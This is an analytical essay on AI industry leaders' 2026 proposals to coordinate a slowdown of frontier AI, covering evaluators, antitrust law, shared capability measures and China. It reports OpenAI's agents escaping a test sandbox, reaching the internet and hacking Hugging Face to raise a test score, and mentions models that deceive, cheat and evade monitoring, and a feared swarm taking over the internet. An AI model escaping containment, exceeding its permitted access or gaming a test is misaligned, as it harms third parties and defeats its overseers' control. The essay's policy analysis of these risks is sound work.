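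Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need for slower development with White House officials. He said pacing was "in everyone's interest". He probably meant that all the companies would gain by slowing down together, since there would be nothing to negotiate if each would gain by slowing down on its own. This reading also fits the signatories' statement that any laboratory would lose too much by slowing down alone.

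These calls followed an incident that OpenAI revealed on 21 July. Its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman later said on a podcast that developers "may have to pace" AI to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities. In that remark, he justified slowing down by how dangerous the models have become and did not mention what competitors do. A company that takes this reason seriously might have to slow down even if no other company did.

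### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, is the most detailed offer. His reasons were the faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face incident. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his proposal, companies could continue training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

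His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible.

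Amodei said Anthropic would take the first step immediately, whatever anyone else did, and he called on governments to make other frontier developers match it. The second step depends on other companies and the third on other governments.

#### The evaluators

Under the first step, evaluators would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the processes that train them. Huamani reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

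But a company can admit evaluators and still go at full speed, and the role Amodei lists for them includes no power to hold a model back. So the only part of the plan that Anthropic accepted unconditionally makes a future slowdown easier to check, while the parts that would directly limit its speed still depend on others. Altman and other rivals could reasonably welcome the evaluators' access and wait to see whether Anthropic's pace changed.

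Anthropic did follow through on the access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive it. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It wanted evaluators with no equity in the company they were judging, and promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

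Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended heavily on that evidence, and it described what was missing as far as it could.

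Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is sensible in a race, since publishing a faster way of doing research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions mean that a rival such as OpenAI has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the reasons for it. Companies trust each other's audited accounts in a similar way, though auditors have had much longer to agree on how to measure profit.

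A bigger problem is that the evaluators found the evidence hard to interpret. METR reported that much of the redacted material could be read in several plausible ways, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. Enforcing a limit on speed would require measuring something close to the acceleration they were studying. If people with privileged access inside one willing company can't measure it reliably, a treaty based on it would be easy to evade or to dispute in good faith. A cruder limit, such as a cap on computing power, might work better because inspectors could count the chips.

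Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about the first step by itself, since METR can't fine Anthropic or stop it from training a model. In a conditional agreement, though, rivals can impose a penalty. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken a shared limit, OpenAI and Google could stop observing it too. This works only if METR can report violations promptly and without the company's permission, and if the other companies aren't already looking for an excuse to leave.

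#### The other companies

The second step would restrict speed directly. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree to. He expects a coordinated slowdown to give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

The step as outlined includes no number. A limit on "unchecked" progress could mean a fixed maximum speed, or that a company may go as fast as it likes once evaluators have checked its models. Under the second reading, a company that became twice as good at safety testing could go almost twice as fast.

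Amodei was more specific in November, when he turned the step into an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following the framework, which it hoped to formalize over time. A law would bind every company at once, so none would have to slow down first and hope the others followed.

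Amodei also came to see China as less of an obstacle to slowing down. In January he had told Minton Beddoes that he couldn't slow down because of adversaries. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes him as later arguing that America can restrain China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He was still asking Congress for tighter controls on chips, so he hadn't dropped his condition about China, but he now thought the United States could slow down somewhat before it was met.

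#### China and other authoritarian states

The third step, an agreement with China, is the least detailed. It would require governments to act, and Amodei concedes that verifying compliance would be a serious challenge. Without an agreement, he would let democracies slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. An agreement would remove that limit, so this step determines how long a slowdown could last.

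By November he wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", two aims that are in tension. He welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Rivals can make small agreements like this before they trust each other, though a hotline doesn't slow anyone down.

### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk quoted the essay on X an hour later and wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the details needed working through but the direction was correct.

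Altman's reply contained the only new commitment. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same". Anthropic had gone first on access without setting conditions, and within three hours its main competitor had promised to match it, which is how such a move is supposed to work. Nobody had made an equivalent first move on speed for others to match.

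Altman was vaguer about speed itself. Huamani quotes him as saying that progress would continue to be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. The slowdown he describes is whatever delay the safety work causes. A company can easily promise this, and outsiders can't check whether it kept the promise because nobody knows how fast it would otherwise have gone.

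OpenAI had published a fuller position a few days before Amodei's essay. Lehane, by then its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if this slowed the models' progress. He also wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI was willing to work with other frontier developers with or without government support. It promised to advocate a slowdown but, like Hassabis in January, didn't say what it would do if it failed to persuade the others. Its leaders put a more concrete proposal to other laboratories in November.

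Musk's three words did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Grech points out that Musk had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, though Berkowitz found the three words surprising because he thought Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk had made a more useful suggestion to The Economist that summer. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit to release, but thought competitors could if they had a week or two to review each one, because they would understand the technology and have an incentive to keep each other honest.

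Competitors would also have an incentive to find fault, since a company gains when its rival's model is late. Or two companies might judge each other leniently to avoid retaliation. Competitors could still be good at finding problems if somebody else decided which ones justified a delay. The testing body that Hassabis proposed in July might make that decision. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, and thought it would need industry funding to pay for skilled staff and enough computing power for large tests.

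David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily rather than wait for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour their own companies.

Sacks's test isn't conclusive, because a company in a real prisoner's dilemma would also decline to go first. He had been promoting the argument that slowing down lets America's adversaries catch up, so by his own reasoning a company might refuse for patriotic reasons. The dare is harder for the four leaders to answer as a group, because they had all endorsed a slower pace on the same day. Each could have announced a specific limit and invited the others to copy it, as Anthropic did with evaluators, without the private negotiations that a joint agreement would require.

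President Trump soon rejected the idea. He said pacing would give China a competitive advantage, and on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy", as Grech recounts. This was a serious obstacle because Amodei's second step needs government support and his third is government action.

Yet on 29 September Trump hosted the companies at the White House and published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the voluntary commitments covered internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and that the White House was considering whether to give them legal force. The signatories had therefore accepted something like Amodei's first step, but the reported commitments included no limit on speed.

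### Zuckerberg declines

Zuckerberg answered Amodei within days, without naming him. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make sure it was safe and secure. "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added, as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Later that month he told NBC News that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination" and that a lab that finds a problem should take whatever time it needs, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

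Zuckerberg makes slowing down conditional on what a company finds in its own models. The advantage over the other offers is that Meta can act on this one even if every rival refuses. Amodei accepts a similar condition for the extreme case. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The weakness of such conditions is that the company judges for itself whether it has found a problem and when it has fixed it.

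The Muse delay is evidence that Meta will sometimes wait, but Meta delayed only the release of one product. It could have gone on training stronger models during those months, and Amodei is mainly worried about how quickly capabilities improve. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much the delay cost Meta, because a company that isn't about to lose its customers can hold back an agent more easily than one whose income depends on having the best model that month.

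Zuckerberg addressed the pace of research by urging companies to commit "the significant majority" of their computing power to serving people, instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. His proposal has a similar aim to the speed limits Amodei proposed in November, and an auditor could check it by looking at how a company used its chips. But a share of computing power is a weak limit when the total is growing. If a company puts 40% of its chips into research and doubles its stock of chips, it doubles its research computing without breaking the rule.

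Besides market forces, Zuckerberg relies on the "significant liability" that companies face if their models cause harm. Mowshowitz and Amodei both consider liability vital but think it isn't enough on its own. A company can lose at most everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't fully deter it from taking a small risk of a disaster whose damage would far exceed that. Courts also act after the harm. Meta's social media products had been in use for years when the company agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about the harm those products could do to young people.

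| Offer | Who must act first | What would count | How anyone would check | What the speaker would then do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every major company and country | A pause, or minimum standards | Not stated | Advocate a pause |
| Amodei, January 2026 | The US government | No chip sales to China | Not stated | Work out the pace with Hassabis |
| Employees' petition, July 2026 | Washington, then other countries | An international framework | Left to the framework | Nothing binding on employers |
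| Amodei's first step, September 2026 | Nobody | No condition | Outside evaluators | Give them access |
| Amodei's second step | Developers in democracies, with government help | Common standards and limits | Outside evaluators | Keep to the limits |
| Amodei's third step | Democratic and authoritarian governments | An agreement between them | Unsolved, as he concedes | Slow down beyond the American lead |
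| Altman, September 2026 | Anthropic, which already had | Access for evaluators | Outside evaluators | Give the same access |
| Zuckerberg, September 2026 | Nobody | A safety problem in Meta's own models | Meta's own judgment | Take the time needed |

### When one refusal is enough

A refusal like Zuckerberg's can prevent an agreement that every other company wants. In a simple example with five companies, slowing down costs a company 2 points in lost business, and each company that slows down makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 point to each of the five. A company that slows down alone gets 1 − 2 = −1, so it won't. If all five slow down, each gets 5 − 2 = 3, which is better than the zero each gets if none of them does.

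Now suppose that one company refuses to slow down. The other four would still get 4 − 2 = 2 points each by slowing down, so they should. But if each of them has promised to slow down only if everyone does, the refusal releases them all and everyone is back at zero. In this example, the agreement collapses because the companies set too strict a condition, even though slowing down would still have benefited the other four.

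There is a good reason to demand that everyone participate. If the other four would go ahead without it, the fifth company gets 4 points of safety by refusing, which is better than the 3 it would get by joining. If its refusal would sink the agreement, it gets nothing by refusing, so it should join. This threat works on a company that values the slowdown but would rather leave it to others, but not on one whose leader sees no benefit in a coordinated slowdown. That company would only lose 2 points by joining, so it refuses, and the other four lose what they would have gained by slowing down without it. Judging by Zuckerberg's public statements, Meta is the second kind of company.

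Unanimity is also hard to reach even when each company is likely to agree. If five companies each have a 90% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least four agree is about 92%. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed deliberate pacing but insisted that a handful of companies must not control it, and wanted broad representation across countries and fields (reported by Huamani). If ten parties each had a veto, the chance of agreement would fall to about 35%. Majority voting would allow broad representation without this problem.

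The case for slowing down without a company that refuses depends on two assumptions. One is that the refuser doesn't take too much business from the others. If its racing reduces each of the other four's payoff by another d points, they each gain 2 − d by slowing down, so they should do it only if d is less than 2. A refuser that is months behind may take little business at first, but d grows as it catches up. The four can therefore tolerate a refuser for longer if it starts further behind or learns much of what it knows from them.

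The other assumption is that each careful company adds to everyone's safety. This is reasonable if the danger grows with the number of powerful systems in use. But if a single badly controlled swarm could take over the internet, as Amodei fears, the risk depends mostly on the least careful company. Four companies would then gain little safety by slowing down while a fifth kept going, so it would make sense for them to slow down only if everyone did. Hassabis's insistence on worldwide minimum standards fits this danger better than his openness to a worldwide pause, because standards could target the reckless developer without stopping the others.

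If Congress passed a limit, Meta would have to obey it even if Zuckerberg objected, and Altman and Amodei would no longer need his promise. Trump's rejection of pacing did more damage to the September plan than Zuckerberg's because Trump can veto a law that would bind all five companies, and he would also have to negotiate with China.

Without a law, the other companies could make their offers depend on how fast Meta moves, whether or not it signs an agreement. Zuckerberg says that Meta takes the time it needs and that most computing power should go to serving people. If Meta does develop its models slowly, its rivals can slow down too. They would need reliable information about Meta's pace, and the audits that Meta accepted at the White House could be a start. According to Open Magazine, Zuckerberg stressed the need at the event to build public confidence that the technology works as intended,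 but his rivals would need the auditors to report specifically on how quickly Meta's unreleased models were improving.

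## Do the leaders put their case to the rivals they blame?

An offer to slow down only works if it reaches someone who can meet its condition. The table below groups twelve of the statements described so far by their first audience, meaning the people the leader was addressing at the time. Each statement cites competitors or a foreign government as a reason to build AI or to build it fast. A statement belongs in the last row only if the leader made it to the party he was blaming, or asked that party to do something.

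| First audience | Statements | Who got the blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospective backer | Altman to Musk, May 2015 | Google |
| Staff and colleagues | Musk to OpenAI's team, February 2016; Brin's memo, February 2025; Brin's town hall, April 2026 | DeepMind; competitors in general; Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Officials and legislators | Altman to intelligence officials, 2017; OpenAI to the White House, March 2025; Altman to the Senate, May 2025 | China, all three times |
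| The public | Musk at xAI's launch, July 2023; Altman's newspaper article, July 2024; Amodei at Davos and in an essay, January 2026; Hassabis at Stanford, published June 2026 | "One company"; authoritarian governments; foreign adversaries; other companies and authoritarian countries; competition in general |
| The party blamed | None | |

Amodei came closest to putting his case to a rival when he shared the stage with Hassabis at Davos. But he named foreign adversaries as the obstacle and said he could work things out with Hassabis. All three statements to officials blame China, and all three to staff blame other companies. An innocent explanation is that officials can restrict China's chips, while engineers can only try to build a better model than Google's.

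The sorting can't show that the leaders never talk to each other. Private conversations leave little record, and the 2015 and 2016 emails became public only because of a lawsuit. Rivals also read newspapers and essays, so a public statement may be partly meant for them. A different dozen would give different totals, especially one with more from the second half of 2026. In June, for example, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers did so "in a verifiable manner", and promised to organize conversations about coordination that would include other AI companies.

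### Katja Grace's challenge

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, asks why coordination is so difficult for Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, four of the people who seem trapped in the race while warning of its dangers. If they talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, she doubts they would fail to win over the other people they need or to work out how to police the agreement. All four are rich and powerful, and one is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She thinks they aren't trying as hard as they could.

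She presses the same point about China's leader, asking whether the executives have no way to reach him, whether he would refuse to talk, or whether they have nothing he wants.

Talking doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma by itself, since each player can promise to slow down and then race. The four would also have to agree on inspections and penalties. But that is easier in a small group. Five companies form only ten pairs of rivals, and most of the leaders have known each other for a decade.

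The leaders' employees have already reached a smaller agreement with their rivals. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, who include senior executives, agreed on a text across four rival companies.

Despite their rivalry, the leaders have also begun to answer one another in public. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published detailed views on regulation within five weeks in the summer of 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found their prescriptions remarkably similar. Altman publicly praised Hassabis's proposal for a testing body, which is rare between these companies. Amodei's plan drew same-day replies in September.

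A private meeting of the four might be unwelcome even if it succeeded. Karpf asks whether the public should let the AI industry regulate itself at all, and a few executives setting the pace of a major technology would be an extreme form of self-regulation. Grace's challenge is still a fair test of sincerity, because a leader who dislikes private deals can make his proposal publicly or ask rivals to join him in seeking a law.

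### What antitrust law forbids

The best reply to Grace is that an agreement to pause might be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds without considering the justification, including agreements to limit output. A court could see a coordinated pause as one of these, because rivals would be promising each other to hold back new models.

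Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies would similarly be arguing that competition in their industry is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might treat them more favourably because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them, but companies can't count on that.

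The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume after meeting defined safety thresholds.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
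| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failure still holds back another's product |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | High, with possible automatic condemnation |
| A statute requires the pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause needs firm commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties to be credible, but each of those would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

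In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs say slower development could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Meta, whose leader had declined to join the others, is not a defendant.

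Supportive words from one company to another may therefore carry some legal risk, even if this suit fails. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. Felstead adds that a lenient federal government couldn't fully protect the companies, because state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

But the law allows any of the companies to slow down on its own. American courts also generally protect competitors who lobby the government together, so the leaders could jointly ask Congress for a binding limit. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an article by Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies can legally do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests.

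The legal boundaries are less clear for cooperation short of a pause. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them. According to the American Action Forum, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew federal guidelines on working with competitors, calling some of their methods outdated, and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

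Felstead suggested in an earlier Lawfare article that Congress could protect safety collaboration with an exemption like the one for sharing information about cyberattacks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed something similar in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Their bill would usefully let AI laboratories share information about threats, but it wouldn't let them agree on how fast to develop AI.

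Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This is some evidence that they mean what they say about the law. A company that was only using antitrust as an excuse would have little reason to ask for an exemption, unless it wanted one for other purposes or expected a refusal.

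Antitrust law gives company leaders a good reason not to sign a private agreement to pause, but a much weaker reason not to publicly propose a measure of progress or to ask rivals to support the same bill.

### Investors and inspectors

Another reply is that Grace's four don't really control their companies. Boards, investors and employees give a chief executive power partly because they expect rapid progress, and they may withdraw that power if he stops delivering such progress. Musk has more control than the others, but he also needs outside capital. Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day, so a promise from him would need the support of Kavukcuoglu and Alphabet.

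Investors have more to fear if their company slows down alone than if its rivals slow down too. Suppose a company has 30% of a market worth $100 billion a year. If it slows down alone and its share falls to 20%, it loses $10 billion in annual revenue. If every company slows down and the market shrinks to $90 billion, with shares unchanged, it loses $3 billion. An investor might resist even the smaller loss, but a leader who fears the larger one should be keen to get his rivals to slow down too.

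Anthropic's leaders have somewhat more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Whatever investors might think of an agreement, they lose very little if their chief executive asks a competitor about one.

Inspection is a more serious obstacle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work, classify it and publish the share that goes to research on new capabilities. In the paper's example, that share is 66% without pacing. With pacing, it is 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

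They admit that the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They think further safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing, a company that reported 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more. That would be too imprecise for fine adjustments of pace but accurate enough to tell 20% from 66%.

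An agreement that included China would need stronger checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would cap the number of calculations used to train a model and ban dangerous research, and inspectors would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. The paper concedes that methods for training the same model with fewer calculations could undermine the plan, because companies could use them to improve their models while staying under the cap.

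None of these systems exists at the scale a pause would need. But companies have to agree on what to measure before anyone can inspect it, and they don't need to trust each other to start discussing that. OpenAI and Anthropic began those discussions in November.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared measure that month and published OpenAI's own figures for it, going back to GPT-3.5. Altman and Brockman drew on his idea in OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a work of the same title, quotes the essay's two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

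Altman and Brockman gave a reason that doesn't depend on rivals. They said that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues the aims its developers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They were addressing their competitors, though as a group. Hours earlier, Amodei had published his second pacing essay, in which he asked Congress to legislate.

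Downes called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that can always rise could still slow development if the safeguards took longer to build than the models, though it wouldn't be a permanent cap.

#### What perplexity measures

Pachocki's measure is perplexity. During pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Researchers calculate its loss by averaging −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The perplexity is then

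perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives the correct token a probability of one eighth every time, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. If it improves to one quarter, its loss falls to about 1.39 and its perplexity to 4. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

Rivals would have to test their models on the same text and use the same units. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 0.25 per character, but one divides text into tokens averaging four characters and the other into tokens averaging five. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25, so their perplexities are about 2.7 and 3.5. The companies could avoid this by reporting loss per character.

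According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Pachocki wanted laboratories to individually adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This resembles the arrangement with the least antitrust risk, because each company makes its own decision. A plaintiff might still argue that shared limits amount to an agreement.

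Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing them anyway and considered perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quoted someone from METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

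#### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve "in kind" and wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, summarizes them and includes his figures.

The main drawback is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers to problems in science, coding and other subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

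Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looked worse without weakening the finished model. If only pretraining were limited, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

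He wants companies to track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that pacing is meant to reduce, but they are harder to measure. A company can calculate loss to several decimal places, while METR's evaluators were significantly uncertain about how much research at Anthropic had accelerated, even with inside access.

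The two sides' positions overlap. Pachocki had proposed using loss along with other measurements, and Kaplan wants to keep loss as one of several. They could start by setting a limit for each measurement and triggering a review when any one limit is crossed, so that a company couldn't avoid review by manipulating a single number.

The exchange is the clearest case of one frontier developer making a proposal to others and getting a technical answer from a named rival. It began with a disclosure against self-interest, which Anthropic matched within weeks. But it is far from an agreement to slow down. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Pachocki and Kaplan have discussed what might trigger a pause, and Pachocki has said in general terms what might lift it. Neither has publicly proposed a numerical limit or a judge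 to enforce it.

### How Washington has answered

The companies have asked Washington for a law, an antitrust exemption or both, and have met a good deal of suspicion. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep out new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

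A company can consistently want both regulation and an exemption, because a law would bind everyone but might take years to pass, while an exemption would let willing companies act sooner. Ferguson's suspicion is more reasonable if the companies want a broad exemption that could also cover prices or access to chips. Congress could write a narrow exemption, limited to capability thresholds that an independent body sets, and see whether the companies still wanted it.

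David Sacks dared the companies to slow down voluntarily. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to that than to a joint pause, because it doesn't prevent one company from stopping alone. But his dare doesn't address the companies' complaint that rivals would pass them. The president objected that pacing would help China, the same argument Altman had made to the Senate. American officials can now use that argument to refuse what some AI leaders are asking for.

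Amodei's 30 November appeal did no better. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on all frontier laboratories to deal with each other directly and immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework." They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. However, state lawmakers can't exempt companies from federal antitrust law, so companies that followed this advice would be taking the legal risk themselves.

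### Reaching China

American executives can't negotiate a treaty, which is a fair answer to Grace's question about China's leader. But the two governments do talk. In September 2026, the White House took steps to establish the US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents and announced them during a state visit. An executive who thinks only China prevents a slowdown could ask the American government to raise the subject in those talks.

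He could also address the leaders of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot. OpenAI's call to "every frontier lab" could apply to these companies as they approach the frontier. Their leaders can't speak for Beijing, but they could publish their loss figures or comment on a proposed limit, as Kaplan did.

The other requests that come with the invitation make it less attractive. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's second essay also supports three bills aimed at restraining China, including one on chip security. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a plan to slow AI while denying China chips was meant to keep China behind. That suspicion would be weaker if the plan specified what China would receive in return.

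At least some Chinese readers can follow the American debate. 凤凰网科技's article appeared within a day of Kaplan's reply and explained to a general audience how pretraining differs from reinforcement learning.

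## Do their accounts stay consistent, and do their actions match?

If a rival really is keeping a leader from slowing down, the leader should give much the same explanation from year to year and to every audience, and should slow down when pressure from that rival eases. A leader's claim can therefore be checked against his earlier claims, what he told other audiences, and what his company did.

Honest people can fail these checks. AI changed so much between 2015 and 2026 that a leader who never revised his views would be hard to trust. A reversal is a change of mind rather than a contradiction if the leader admits the old view, names something he has learned since, and shows why it answers the reason he gave for that view. In *Our principles*, OpenAI sets a similar standard by promising to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

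### Musk in 2023

In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter that asked AI companies to stop developing their most powerful models for six months. He launched xAI in July, about two months before a pause that began with the letter would have ended. He reasoned that if someone was going to build AGI, "he might as well try to be the first to build it", according to a New Yorker account relayed by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project.

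Launching xAI added a competitor to the race, but it didn't break the letter's terms. The letter asked everyone to pause, and signing it didn't oblige Musk to stay out of the industry if the others refused. In its first weeks, xAI also had no powerful model to stop training.

His explanation is harder to defend, because the reasons he gave at the launch, that AGI seemed to be coming and that no one company should dominate it, applied just as well in March. The difference by the launch was that the letter had failed. If he had said "I asked for a pause, the other companies refused, so I am building too", that would have been a clear change of mind.

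Musk came closer to an explanation in 2025, when he said he had dragged his feet and then realized that AI was happening with or without him. But Altman had made that argument to him in May 2015, and they founded OpenAI partly because of it, so it can hardly have been new to him after the 2023 pause letter.

### Amodei in January, August and September

Amodei accounts for his 2023 position much better, because he states it and connects it to what has changed since. In September 2026 he wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared studying alignment in those early models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those faults directly.

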